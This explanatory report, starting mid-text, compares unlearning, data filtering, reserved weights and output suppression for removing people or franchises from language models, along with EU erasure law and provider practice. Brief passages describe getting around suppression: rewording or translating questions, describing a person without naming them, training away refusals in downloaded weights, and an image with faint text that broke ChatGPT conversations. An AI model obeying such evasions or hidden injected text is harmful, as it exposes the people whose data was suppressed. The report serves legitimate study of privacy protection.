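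The weights would also have to differ between facts about the same person, but page views don't distinguish between those facts. Extra weight could make things worse in models that have just been fine-tuned, since some such models lost popular facts faster than rare ones.

Borisiuk and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on the forget set before erasing those facts made forgetting smoother. The models also kept 10% to 50% more of their other knowledge than when the researchers erased facts directly from pretrained models. However, some of that forgetting may only undo the extra training.

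### Protecting neighbours during unlearning

Most other methods try to protect neighbour knowledge directly. In *GONE*, Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026) took facts from Wikidata, a public database, and wrote questions about each one, some direct, some reversed, and some that take two or three steps to reach the fact. Their method, NEDS, combines NPO with ordinary training on up to ten facts closely connected to the target. The table shows some of their results for Llama-3-8B. The first three columns measure forgetting, and higher is better in every column.

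| Method | Direct questions | Reversed questions | Multi-step questions | Retained facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.074 | 0.096 | 0.112 | 0.728 |
| Gradient difference | 0.134 | 0.142 | 0.139 | 0.908 |
| NPO | 0.635 | 0.209 | 0.406 | 0.938 |
| NEDS | 1.000 | 0.725 | 1.000 | 0.698 |

After unlearning with NEDS, the model failed every direct and multi-step question, while its score on retained facts fell by only three points. NPO erased much less, but its score on retained facts was much higher, having risen by 21 points during unlearning. The model can't have gained that much knowledge, so the score probably also reflects how it phrases its answers. On Mistral-7B, NEDS scored higher than NPO on retained facts, at 0.839 against 0.717.

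Dahal and colleagues deliberately excluded the logical limit from their test by checking only retained facts that couldn't lead back to the target in three or fewer steps. After erasing Einstein's Nobel Prize, for example, they might check where Einstein was born but not who else won the prize. The scores therefore measure technical damage fairly cleanly, but they don't cover the facts that people would argue about. Each target was also a single fact, whereas removing a celebrity involves hundreds.

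The method still worked when the researchers corrupted up to 80% of the facts it was meant to protect. This would help a provider with a poor list of neighbours. It also suggests that much of the benefit may come from training on some related text, whichever neighbours it covers.

Xu and colleagues address a different kind of damage, which spreads through ordinary words. To erase an author's birthplace, their method concentrates the training penalty on the words that reveal the place instead of penalising the whole sentence, which should limit this damage.

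### Repairing neighbours afterwards

A provider can also erase the target first and then restore whatever else the model lost. *Machine Unlearning Under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the retain set into material closely related to the target and material remote from it. The first phase raises the loss on the forget set while holding the loss on the remote material at its original level. This phase leaves out the closely related material because training on it would counteract the forgetting.

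In the second phase, they train on the related material but subtract the part of each update that would affect the other two sets:

$$g = g_{\text{near}} - \text{Proj}_V(g_{\text{near}})$$

Here $g_{\text{near}}$ is the gradient for the related material, and $V$ is the plane containing the gradients for the forget set and the remote material. This technique is called gradient projection.

Projection subtracts more of a neighbour's repair update the closer the neighbour is to the target. If we ignore the remote material, a neighbour whose gradient has a cosine similarity of $c$ with the target's keeps an update $\sqrt{1-c^2}$ times its original length. That is 80% at a similarity of 0.6 and 31% at 0.95. Nothing remains if the two gradients point in the same direction, so projection can repair moderate overlap but not complete overlap.

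With projection, the model also gradually began to get forgotten items right again, even though the average loss on the forget set stayed steady. Suppose ten forgotten items each have a loss of 3. If five fall to 0.1 and five rise to 5.9, the average is still 3, but the model has relearned half of them.

Cheng and colleagues therefore added a penalty for changing the spread of the losses. It uses the Wasserstein-2 distance, which is related to the distance that Opt-Out applies to the weights. They sort the old and new losses and take the root mean square of the differences between them. In the example, every item has moved by 2.9, so the distance is 2.9 even though the average hasn't changed.

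In the reported tests, the full method beat earlier ones at both forgetting and preserving related material. However, most of the tests removed one narrow category from a broader one, such as one kind of image from a group of similar kinds. The results don't show how well the method would remove information about a politician from a language model while preserving information about the politician's colleagues.

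Li and colleagues' method repairs a model's knowledge of entities whose internal representations overlap with those of the targets. Before unlearning, it compares the targets with a list of entities the provider wants to protect, and flags any protected entities that overlap. After unlearning, it retrains the model on the flagged entities while continuing gradient ascent on the targets. It also pushes the two groups' representations apart and uses a form of gradient projection.

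Gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B lowered the score for entities that were not supposed to be erased from 0.842 to 0.498, and the repair raised it to 0.800. For the entities that were supposed to be erased, the score fell from 0.830 to 0.377, but the repair raised it to 0.590. The repair therefore reversed about 88% of the unwanted damage and 47% of the intended forgetting.

Across general facts and medical terms, the repair on Llama reversed 71% to 94% of the damage and 45% to 54% of the forgetting. On Qwen2.5-7B, it reversed 50% to 68% of the damage and at most 13% of the forgetting. Qwen kept a larger share of the forgetting, but unlearning had lowered its scores for the requested entities by only 13% to 22%. Li and colleagues describe the requested entities as remaining suppressed, which overstates the result for Llama, where the repair reversed about half of the forgetting.

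As in ELUDe, all of these repairs depend on the provider listing what to protect, and a head of state has thousands of neighbours.

### Choosing what to erase

Deep unlearning adds facts to the forget set, but a larger forget set can also cause more damage. *UPCORE* (2025) instead removes outliers, items unlike the rest of the set. This reduced collateral damage with three unlearning methods, and the model still tended to forget the removed items. For a celebrity, the outliers might be passages on their page that are about something else, such as a film's weather delays or a stadium's history.

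A provider first has to find the relevant text. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 4,616 hit songs and 50 books. The aim was to stop a model from reproducing a work word for word while leaving it able to answer questions about the work. The researchers divided each work into overlapping passages and gave the model 100 characters at a time. They counted a passage as extractable if the model assigned a probability of at least 0.1% to the exact next 100 characters.

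The researchers used SimNPO, an unlearning method, to try to remove 50 works from each of six models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They used three search methods to find matching text in large training collections, and that text became the forget set. As a check, they also built a forget set directly from the test passages. No real provider would test itself this way, but it shows what happens when finding the right text isn't a problem.

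| Source of the forget set | Fall in extractable passages from requested works | Fall in extractable passages from other works |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search, pretraining text | 21.4% | 23.4% |
| Keyword search, later training text | 20.5% | 26.1% |
| Exact-match search | 21.6% | 26.2% |
| The test passages themselves | 99.4% | 86.3% |

With the search methods, the models lost slightly more of the works they were supposed to keep than of those they were supposed to forget. With the exact passages, they lost nearly everything they were supposed to forget, but also most of what they were supposed to keep. One song's lyrics don't normally imply another's, so this damage is a side effect of the removal method. The models may have become worse at reciting any text.

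The unlearning method also mattered a lot. When Jha and colleagues gave the same keyword-search results to three of the models, the SimNPO method removed 10.5% of the requested passages and the UNDIAL method removed 98.2%. But UNDIAL also removed 83.5% of the passages from other works. When given the exact passages instead of search results, UNDIAL left average performance on general tests almost unchanged.

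Factual knowledge of the works declined less. When SimNPO was used with the exact passages, accuracy on questions about the works' content fell by an average of 6.5 percentage points, although Qwen3-8B's fell by 21.9. A studio that only wants a model to stop reciting a script needs less removed than one that wants the model to forget its superhero, but even suppressing recitation affected other works.

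### Filtering the training data

Developers could instead keep the model from learning about the subject by filtering text about it out of the pretraining data, as they already do with some dangerous material. Filtering leaves less to recover than unlearning does, because the model never trains on the removed text.

Filtering out a famous subject would require finding nearly all the text about it. Jha and colleagues found pieces of the song "Never Gonna Give You Up" in at least 147 documents in one training collection, and other copies in a file of Python code, a newspaper report on a flash mob and a sandwich review. Popular works also spread quickly. Morgan Wallen's song "Smile" came out on 31 December 2024, and a collection of web pages from January 2025 contained certain 50-word passages from it more than 10,000 times. Even deleting every exact copy might not be enough. In earlier work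 cited by Jha and colleagues, models completed passages word for word after developers had removed all exact matches.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter for hazardous biology that caught 98% of the hazardous text, but only 44% of what it deleted was hazardous. If a million documents were relevant to a celebrity, an equally accurate filter would miss 20,000 of them and delete about 1.2 million others by mistake. A search for the celebrity's name would probably be more precise, but it would miss nicknames and descriptions such as "the former president".

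The missed documents matter because a model could still learn a lot from 20,000 mentions. Correctly deleting a million documents about a head of state also causes problems, because it would remove information about elections, treaties and other politicians. A developer could instead delete only the sentences that name the person, but the surrounding text might still imply what they did.

### Giving the subject its own weights

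Shilov and colleagues tested another form of prevention, which confines what the model learns about a subject to a small part of the network. During training, text labelled as about the target updates only a reserved set of weights, while text without a confident label can update all of them. After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero. The entanglement experiment used the same kind of training.

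The researchers also tried this on biology, in another Wikipedia-trained model of the same size. They compared it with two models trained on filtered data. The weak filter removed only biology articles, while the strict one also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. When performance on other topics was equal, the model with reserved weights did worse on biology than either filtered model. It needed about 5% more computing than ordinary training to reach the same general performance.

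The biology knowledge was also hard to restore. The researchers retrained each model on a mixture of biology and other text until it was as good at biology as an unfiltered model. This took 350 training steps for the model with reserved weights, the same as for the strictly filtered model, but only 50 for a model unlearned with RMU.

For famous subjects, the most useful result is that the method can confine most of what a model learns from unlabelled text. In another experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on English and Spanish stories and tried to confine the Spanish to reserved weights. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they removed the reserved weights, the model's Spanish was only as good as that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of Spanish, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. The unlabelled Spanish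 had mostly updated the reserved weights, because those weights already handled Spanish.

If the same happened with a celebrity, passing mentions that a filter missed might end up in the reserved weights too. But Spanish has its own vocabulary, while a sentence about a celebrity uses almost entirely words the model needs for other subjects. Biology also took up far more of the Wikipedia text than any one person would. The models were tiny by current standards, although less unlabelled Spanish leaked into the other weights as model size increased from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

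Labelling whole documents also causes problems when a document covers more than one person. If a developer labels an article about Obama and Biden as being about Obama, training on it updates only the weights reserved for Obama. Deleting those weights then also removes whatever the model learned about Biden from that article. If the developer leaves the article unlabelled, some of what it says about Obama may reach the rest of the network.

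A model also has limited room for separate subjects. If each subject took one attention head per layer, as biology did, 32 subjects would use up every head. One person would probably need much less space than all of biology, and larger models have more room, but a developer could hardly reserve weights for everyone who might later object.

### Requests that arrive after training

Both forms of prevention require the developer to know the subject before training starts. That is plausible for a few large franchises, whose owners can give the developer lists of titles and characters, but much less so for a private person, who may discover only after a model's release that it can output their address.

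A developer could instead reserve weights for a whole category, such as home addresses and phone numbers, and then delete those weights. This would cover people who never made a request, but it might also remove the addresses of shops and hospitals. Shilov and colleagues tested only a language and an academic subject, so it is unclear whether the technique would work for scattered personal details.

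If a model has already been trained without reserved weights, prevention can help only when the developer trains a replacement. Until then, the provider has to use unlearning or suppress the answers.

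## Who can demand removal, and what do providers do in practice?

A living person in the European Union can ask an AI company to erase their personal data, but the company can refuse if the public has a stronger interest in the information. Many of the people models have learned the most about therefore have the hardest time getting their data erased. A film studio has no such right over a superhero and has to rely on copyright and trade mark law. When providers agree to a request, they mostly suppress the information. European regulators tolerate this for now because nobody can yet guarantee removal.

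### The right to erasure and the public-role test

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lists six grounds on which a person can require an organisation to erase data about them. One is that the organisation processed the data unlawfully. Another is that the person has objected to the processing and the organisation has no overriding reason to continue.

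Objections matter most for AI training, because companies that collect text from the web rarely ask for consent. They usually claim a "legitimate interest" in using the data, which makes the use lawful only if the interests of the people described don't outweigh it. If someone objects, the company has to weigh those interests again for that person's case.

The right to erasure does not apply where an organisation needs the data to exercise freedom of expression and information. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, in *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*, also lists exceptions for archiving, research and legal claims, among others.

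Google Spain is the leading case on how fame affects the balance. Mario Costeja González complained that a Google search for his name led to newspaper notices from 1998 about the auction of his property to pay debts. In 2014, the EU's Court of Justice held that a search engine may have to drop such links from the results for a person's name, even if the pages themselves are lawful. The person's rights normally outweigh both the company's commercial interest and the public's interest in finding the page that way, but this can change for particular reasons, such as the person's role in public life. Taylor Wessing's *The evolution of the EU's right to be forgotten* points out that the right to erasure itself already existed under a 1995 directive.

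The newspaper kept the notices in its archive, and the ruling covered only searches for his name. The case that made the right to be forgotten famous was therefore about suppression. A search engine can do this precisely by dropping one link from the results for one name.

### Personal data inside the weights

These rights apply to a trained model only if the model contains personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, addressed this question in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (December 2024). It said that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's weights even though the weights contain no readable record of anyone.

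A model counts as anonymous, and so falls outside the GDPR, only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training text directly from it. The likelihood of obtaining such data by questioning the model, whether on purpose or by accident, must also be insignificant. Regulators have to consider every means that anyone is reasonably likely to use to get the data. The EDPB counts inaccurate statements that a model infers about a person as personal data.

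This test is much stricter than checking a chatbot's answers. A model that anyone can download may need to resist more kinds of attack than one that only a company's employees can use. A downloadable model would probably fail if someone could recover erased data from it, as Hu, Tian and colleagues did with postcodes. The risk must also be insignificant for every person in the training data, so even completely erasing one person doesn't make a model anonymous.

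In *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2026), France's regulator, the CNIL, takes the view that large language models trained on public sources generally contain personal data, especially about public figures. It considers retraining without the person's data the most effective response to a person's request. Where retraining would be disproportionate, it recommends output filters, provided they are robust. A provider can also collect several requests for a periodic retraining and use filters in the meantime. The GDPR normally allows one month to respond, which can be extended by up to two more.

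Two of the CNIL's examples show how a person's role can affect the outcome. In one, a public figure asks a company to erase them from a language model that correctly describes their official functions. Retraining would be very expensive, so the company may in principle refuse. In the other, a model built for insurers reveals the financial settlement of an ordinary person's claim, and the company must in principle propose a solution.

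Retraining a given model costs about the same whether the developer leaves out a famous person or an obscure one, so cost alone can't explain the difference. The CNIL weighs the cost against the sensitivity of the data and the harm that disclosure could do. A leaked settlement would harm a claimant more than an accurate job description would harm an official. The CNIL also warns that if unlearning methods improve, companies may have to grant requests they can refuse today.

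The EDPB reached a similar position in July 2026 in its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), where it acknowledged that developers cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model. It says a developer that unintentionally collects especially sensitive data, such as data about health or political opinions, should delete the data from its training sets, test whether anyone can extract them from the model, and filter the output. If the data still appear in an answer, the developer should block them immediately and consider unlearning in the longer term. The EDPB would accept unlearning as an alternative to filters or retraining if unlearning could guarantee deletion.

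Part of this reasoning comes from a 2019 judgment in which the Court of Justice held that the ban on processing sensitive data binds a search engine only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), a legal commentary, objects that the comparison with search engines may not hold, because an AI company can't remove one person's data from a model and can only filter its output.

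Filtering a model's output, like delisting a link, leaves the underlying information in place. But filtering is less reliable, because a search engine can consistently exclude a specific link, while a model can word the same fact in many ways, some of which a filter will miss.

### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The European Commission's changes to the GDPR are still proposals. The Commission put them forward on 19 November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU technology law, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, as Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports. The Parliament had not adopted a position by then, and negotiations have to wait until it does, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data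 rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

The most important one for AI training concerns legitimate interest. At present, a developer must define its interest, show that it needs the data to pursue that interest, and show that the rights of the people described don't override it. The Council's Article 88 bis would state in the GDPR that companies can rely on legitimate interest when they develop and operate AI.

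Critics disagree about how much this would change. According to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, the privacy organisation noyb argues that the change would give companies a presumption that their interest prevails. European Law Blog's *A Tempting Shortcut* argues more narrowly that the clause would formally keep the tests of necessity and balance, but lawmakers would settle in advance part of what each company now has to prove, which could influence the rest of the assessment. The narrower reading fits the wording better because the Council's version still refers to the existing right to object.

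Any effect on erasure would be mostly indirect. If a developer's legal basis became harder to challenge, fewer people could demand erasure on the ground that the company had used their data unlawfully. People could still object because of their own situation.

The Council also wants to clarify when an organisation can treat a request as excessive. Lewis Silkin gives the example of someone who sends many near-identical requests solely to harm the organisation. A person who complains repeatedly because a false statement keeps coming back should not fit that description.

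Kleine Zeitung's *Datenschützer warnt* reports, citing noyb, that a German government position paper calls for largely abolishing people's rights to information and correction where AI systems are concerned.

### Franchises, the dead and rights in a likeness

The GDPR protects only living human beings, so it gives no rights to Harry Potter or the companies that own the franchise. Copyright protects the text of the books, the images in the films and, in many countries, sufficiently distinctive characters, but not bare facts, such as that Ron Weasley has a sister. Trade marks cover names and logos used in business. A studio can therefore object when a model reproduces a script or draws its hero, but it has little basis for demanding that a provider remove knowledge of the plot from the model.

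Courts have disagreed about whether a model's weights can infringe copyright. In November 2025, the High Court in London held in Getty Images v Stability AI that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of its training photographs, because its weights did not store or reproduce them. A week later, a regional court in Munich ruled for the German music rights society GEMA, holding that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorised. Under the Munich ruling, a filter that hides the lyrics would leave the infringing copy in place, so a rights holder would have grounds to demand removal. Reliable suppression would come much closer to resolving the copyright claim under the London court's reasoning.

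The GDPR lets member states make their own rules about dead people's data. Denmark extends protection for ten years after death, and France lets people leave instructions for their data. In most places, however, an estate can't use data protection law to have information about the dead person removed from a model.

Rights in a person's likeness fill some of these gaps, but they vary widely and concern the use of a face, name or voice rather than knowledge about someone. California lets living people sue over unauthorised commercial use of their likeness and gives the heirs of well-known people similar rights for 70 years. It has also had specific rules on digital replicas since 2025. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 also covers tools whose main purpose is to imitate people without permission. The United Kingdom has no such general right, so celebrities there often have to argue that a false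 endorsement misleads buyers. The US federal Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove intimate images, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. It protects private people as well as famous ones, but it applies to published images and not to the weights of the model that made them.

### Asking a chatbot's provider

Anyone can ask OpenAI to keep their personal data out of ChatGPT's answers, whether or not they have an account. OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* explains the procedure, which starts with a form called "Remove personal data from ChatGPT responses". OpenAI offers to suppress the information in responses but does not promise to change the model's weights. BGR's *Here's How To Delete Your Personal Data From ChatGPT* lists this form alongside separate options for deleting an account and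 for keeping one's own chats out of training.

Applicants have to prove their identity, explain why the information is inaccurate, excessive, irrelevant or no longer appropriate, and provide links to chats in which it appeared. Providing links is easier for someone whose details come up whenever a user types their name than for the owners of e-mail addresses like those that Ashuach and colleagues extracted, which appeared only after particular words from the training text. The CNIL recommends that developers search for such data themselves, with a prepared set of prompts.

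OpenAI then weighs the request against freedom of expression and the public interest. It considers whether the person has a role in public life and whether the information relates to that role. It also considers how old and how sensitive the information is, and whether the person was a child when it was published. A politician's medical history should therefore be easier to suppress than their voting record. OpenAI says ChatGPT may give information about people who appear often on the public internet, such as public figures. Many of the people most likely to appear in its answers therefore have a weak claim to be left out.

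Outsiders can't easily measure how well the suppression works. Tony McChrystal, who runs a reputation-management firm, writes for the Society for Computers & Law that providers' procedures often block a particular phrasing for a time, but a new prompt can later produce a similar claim. This is one practitioner's experience, and his firm makes money from people with such problems. Still, it is consistent with experiments in which a different prompt brought back facts that had apparently been removed from a model.

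OpenAI can also act before training. In the Irish case from 2023, it promised to filter the complainant's verified data out of future training. This is closer to removal, but it helps only once a new model replaces the old one.

ChatGPT's answers may also contain personal data found through a web search. OpenAI says a successful request keeps the data out of ChatGPT's responses but does not remove it from websites or search engines, which the person has to contact separately. The CNIL warns that people may wrongly conclude that a model has memorised something when another part of the product supplied it.

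People covered by EU or UK law can use a Google form to object to the processing of their data or ask for a correction when Gemini gives inaccurate information about them. Anthropic has a separate privacy policy for people who don't use its products but whose data may appear in its training text. According to McChrystal, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) recognises that such rights are harder to fulfil when the data are embedded in a model, but it does not excuse companies from fulfilling them.

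### Depicting people in pictures and video

Providers of image and video tools set rules about whom their products may depict. When OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT in March 2025, it stopped blocking pictures of adult public figures by default and let those figures opt out. A provider can honor such an opt-out without changing the model's weights.

OpenAI set stricter rules for living people in Sora 2, a video generator launched with a social app on 30 September 2025. Users were supposed to have their likeness appear in other people's videos only after recording themselves and giving permission. Some videos still imitated the actor Bryan Cranston without his consent, and OpenAI strengthened its protections after he raised the matter with the actors' union SAG-AFTRA.

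The consent rule didn't cover historical figures, and users made many videos of dead celebrities. Zelda Williams, the daughter of the actor Robin Williams, publicly asked people to stop sending her AI videos of her father. In mid-October, OpenAI paused depictions of Martin Luther King Jr. at his estate's request, after users made disrespectful videos of him. It also began accepting requests from representatives of other recently deceased public figures. Company policy thus gave families a remedy that data protection law in most countries would not have.

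OpenAI at first expected rights holders to opt out if they didn't want their fictional characters used in Sora, its video app. Videos of well-known cartoon characters spread immediately, and within days its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised rights holders control closer to prior permission. In December 2025, Disney agreed to license more than 200 characters to OpenAI for Sora, but the agreement excluded actors' faces and voices. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would close the app, and the Disney agreement ended too.

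OpenAI could change these rules within days because it ran the video generator on its own computers. The developer of a downloadable model such as Stable Diffusion cannot change the copies people have already downloaded.

### When a filter blocks everyone with the same name

In late November 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". It would start an answer, stop when it reached the name and display an error message. Users soon found the same problem with Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. The way the answers broke off suggests that the model had begun to produce the name and a separate filter had stopped it.

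Some of these people had good reason to complain about ChatGPT. Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 over false claims by the chatbot that he was guilty in a bribery scandal in which he had been the whistle-blower. ChatGPT had also generated false claims that Turley, an American law professor, had committed sexual harassment. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged David Mayer's name by mistake, and it lifted the block within days.

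While it lasted, the block affected everyone called David Mayer. One of them, a theatre historian in Manchester who died in 2023, had already spent years dealing with problems caused by a wanted militant who had used his name as an alias. Similarly, a teacher with a pupil called David Faber could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list.

The damage to namesakes depends on how often people ask about them. Let $t$ be the number of answers in a month that would mention the person who wanted the block, and $n$ the number that would mention anyone else with the same name. The share of blocked answers that concern the wrong person is:

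$$\text{wrong-person share} = \frac{n}{t+n}$$

Suppose a provider blocks every answer that contains a certain name. If a celebrity with an unusual name appears in 100,000 of those answers and their namesakes appear in 100, then 0.1% of the blocked answers concern the wrong person. If a private individual with a common name appears in 5 and their namesakes appear in 5,000, then 99.9% concern the wrong person.

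Blocking the celebrity's name would still deprive users of more answers in total, and many of those users would have had good reason to ask. But nearly all of those answers would be about the celebrity, who requested the block, whereas nearly all the answers lost by blocking the private individual's name would be about strangers who share it. Blocking a private person with a rare name removes the fewest answers, while blocking a famous person with a common name can remove many about that person and many about others. For example, a filter for the basketball player Michael Jordan would also stop ChatGPT from discussing the prominent machine-learning researcher of the same name.

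A narrower filter could block a name only when it appears with certain other words. Blocking "Brian Hood" next to "bribery" would spare most other Brian Hoods, but it would miss a reworded accusation and hide the true story of how Hood exposed the scandal. Editing the model's weights can also affect people with similar names. When Lu and colleagues erased Bill Clinton from an image generator, Bill Murray became hard to preserve.

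The CNIL prefers general rules that detect and mask personal data over a blacklist of people who have objected. A rule against giving out home phone numbers, for instance, doesn't single out people who share a name with someone who has objected. But it wouldn't help someone in Hood's position, because the problem there was a false statement about him. A rule that masked every name would make a chatbot useless for questions about politics or history.

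The CNIL warns that a blacklist may also make it easier to identify the people who objected, and ChatGPT users compiled a list of blocked names by trying different ones. Someone could also use a blocked name to sabotage a conversation. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer, showed that an image containing "David Mayer" in barely visible text could interrupt a ChatGPT conversation.

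## Which approach suits which kind of person or property?

For most famous people and franchises, suppressing particular outputs does less harm than trying to remove the subject from the model. Private individuals have a stronger claim to removal, and removing one person probably does little damage. But thousands of removals could do a lot of damage, and researchers have not shown that any method removes everything. Developers therefore usually need to suppress outputs about a private individual straight away, then either remove the person in a batch with other requests or exclude them from the next model.

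### What the choice depends on

A provider has to find out whether the model's weights contain the information. If a chatbot took an address from a web search or made up a criminal conviction, there is no stored fact to unlearn, so the provider can only correct or block the answer.

The choice also depends on how strong the claim to removal is. Someone hiding from a violent former partner has far more to lose if a model correctly states their address than a minister does if it correctly states their job title, and European law treats the two cases differently.

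The choice also depends on who might look for the information. Suppression is usually enough for casual users, who ask once or twice and give up after a refusal. A determined user may get around it by rewording the question, asking in another language or, as in ShadowBench, describing the person without using a name.

Someone who has the weights can run the model without filters and try to train away its refusals. Bogen and colleagues point out that every developer who builds a product on a downloadable model has to add their own filters. Only removal before release could protect a person whose stalker runs the model at home.

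Finally, the provider has to consider how much other knowledge a removal would damage and how many requests it will have to handle. It can make rough estimates of both.

### What one removal costs other users

Suppose a removal makes the model less accurate about the target's neighbours. The number of answers that get worse per million queries is:

$$\text{cost} = 1{,}000{,}000 \times s \times d$$

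Here $s$ is the share of queries that touch the neighbours and $d$ is the fall in accuracy on those queries.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of queries involve a celebrity's neighbours and accuracy on those queries falls by 5 percentage points. The model then gives 500 more wrong answers per million queries. If only one query in ten million involves a private individual's neighbours, the same fall adds 0.005 wrong answers per million, or one in 200 million.

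The example assumes that each removal lowers accuracy equally, so the whole difference comes from how often people ask about the neighbours. Experiments disagree about whether erasing popular facts damages more of a model's other knowledge, but even if it doesn't, the damage around a celebrity will affect far more users.

For a celebrity, the neighbour score may fall by more than 5 points. In the RWKU tests on famous people, NPO lowered it by 18 points, which would mean about 1,800 worse answers per million.

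Suppression has drawbacks as well. Users lose answers about the celebrity under either approach, but a clumsy refusal instruction can also block answers about neighbours, as it did in RWKU and, with the smaller of the two models tested, in ELUDe. The provider can rewrite or withdraw an instruction within minutes, whereas reversing a removal means restoring an older copy of the weights, which would also undo every removal made since that copy.

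### How small removals add up

The figure of 0.005 answers per million understates the harm from private removals because it counts only damage to neighbours. Unlearning also slightly weakens the whole model, which affects every query.

If a model kept 97% of its usefulness after each removal request, it would have 54% left after 20 requests. Ren and colleagues report that methods that change the weights often reduce usefulness by much more than 3% per request, and that providers are likely to receive far more than 20.

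Part of the problem is that requests overlap. When a new request contains text similar to an old one, training again targets knowledge it has already weakened. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) calls the result "cascading degradation". At similar levels of forgetting, handling requests one after another damaged the model more than handling each one independently, and the damage grew as requests accumulated.

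Private individuals' requests may be especially prone to this because their records share phrases. *FIT to Forget* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "My name is Alice" and "My name is Bob". If a provider erases thousands of such sentences one after another, the training can push the probability of the shared words towards zero.

The FIT method skips passages that resemble earlier requests. It still uses such a passage if leaving it out would noticeably change the model's loss on the request, since that suggests the passage contains something specific, such as a new name. FIT also chooses a gentler or harsher unlearning method for each request and changes only the quarter of the model's layers that matter most to that request.

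The researchers tested this by training models on invented personal, copyrighted and harmful material, then making 300 requests in a row to erase it. A reference version of Llama-3-8B that was never trained on this material scored 65.97% on the MMLU exam. After the 300 requests, the model scored 65.56% with FIT, 58.35% with NPO, and 24.42% with gradient ascent, which is about the same as guessing.

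Much of the damage again didn't show up in MMLU scores. The researchers also compared each model's knowledge of the invented material it was meant to keep with the reference model's, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. FIT scored 0.88 after 60 requests and 0.71 after 300, while NPO scored 0.28 and 0.09.

A rough calculation allows this general loss to be compared with the harm to neighbours. NPO lost 7.62 MMLU points over 300 requests, or about 0.025 points per request. If ordinary queries suffered equally, each request would make 254 answers per million worse, compared with about 14 for FIT. Choi and colleagues' method lowered MMLU by 4.9 points for each famous person it erased, which would mean 49,000 worse answers per million.

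| Removed | Worse answers per million: neighbours (invented figures) | Worse answers per million: general loss (scaled from MMLU) |
|---|---|---|
| One celebrity | 500 | 49,000 |
| One private individual | 0.005 | 14 to 254 |
| 1,000 private individuals | 5 | 14,000 to 254,000 |

These figures are rough estimates, because exam questions differ from what people ask a chatbot, the two studies used different versions of Llama, and the last row assumes that losses keep adding up at the same rate. The loss with FIT was also barely larger than its margin of error. But the table does suggest that removing many private individuals can still noticeably lower a model's exam scores, even though each person has few links to other subjects. A thousand small removals would lower scores less than removing one celebrity would at FIT's rate, but about five times as much at NPO's.

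A provider that received 1% as many removal requests from private individuals as Google receives for its search results would reach a thousand in less than three months.

### Can a provider stop the damage from accumulating?

Belieni, Erthal and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections*, keep each new removal from disturbing earlier ones. Before changing a layer, they adjust the update:

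$$\tilde{G} = G(I - VV^\top)$$

Here $G$ is the planned update, and the columns of $V$ are the main directions in which previously erased texts activated that layer. The adjustment cancels any part of the update that would change the layer's response in those directions. It applies to the retain term too, so that repairing other knowledge doesn't restore the erased facts.

The researchers tried this on 20 of RWKU's famous people, erasing four at a time from Llama-3.2-3B. With SimNPO, a variant of NPO, the model's usefulness score fell from 0.724 after the first group to 0.620 after the fifth. With the adjustment, it fell only from 0.726 to 0.720. All four scores are well above the original model's 0.497 because the researchers trained the model on questions about the other 180 people and then used those questions in the test. The scores are therefore better evidence of the method's stability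 than of how much knowledge survived.

Each group of targets also limits later changes to the model. The researchers allowed each group up to 256 protected directions per layer, so 12 groups could take up every direction in a layer with 3,072 inputs. The provider could then no longer change that layer. Saving fewer directions per group leaves room for more groups but protects earlier removals less well.

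Refusal training also caused cumulative damage, although it only suppresses knowledge. When Belieni and colleagues used it on TOFU's invented authors, two at a time, the 3-billion-parameter model's usefulness fell from 0.634 after the first pair to 0.056 after the fifth. Damage therefore builds up whenever a provider keeps changing the weights, whether to remove knowledge or only to suppress it.

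Other methods have also slowed the losses. In *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026), a model using SimNPO lost 37.1% of the knowledge it was supposed to keep over four consecutive requests to erase news articles. Adding a term that separates the representations of erased text from the rest cut the loss to 3.0%, although the model also forgot less with each request. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports a method that erased 400 question-answer pairs in five rounds while keeping the model's score on the erased material close to that of a retrained model.

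These results may not carry over to other settings. A model treated with the method from *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation* still scored 62.17% on MMLU after 300 removal requests in the FIT experiments, but when Belieni and colleagues tested the method on smaller models, those models lost nearly all of their usefulness within three rounds. None of these studies tested thousands of requests.

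Ren and colleagues suggest erasing all the requested material afresh whenever new requests arrive. Starting from the original weights would stop one removal from adding to the damage of another, but the provider would have to keep all the data people had asked it to delete. Erasing many people at once is also difficult. In RWKU, gradient ascent began to break the model at 30 targets.

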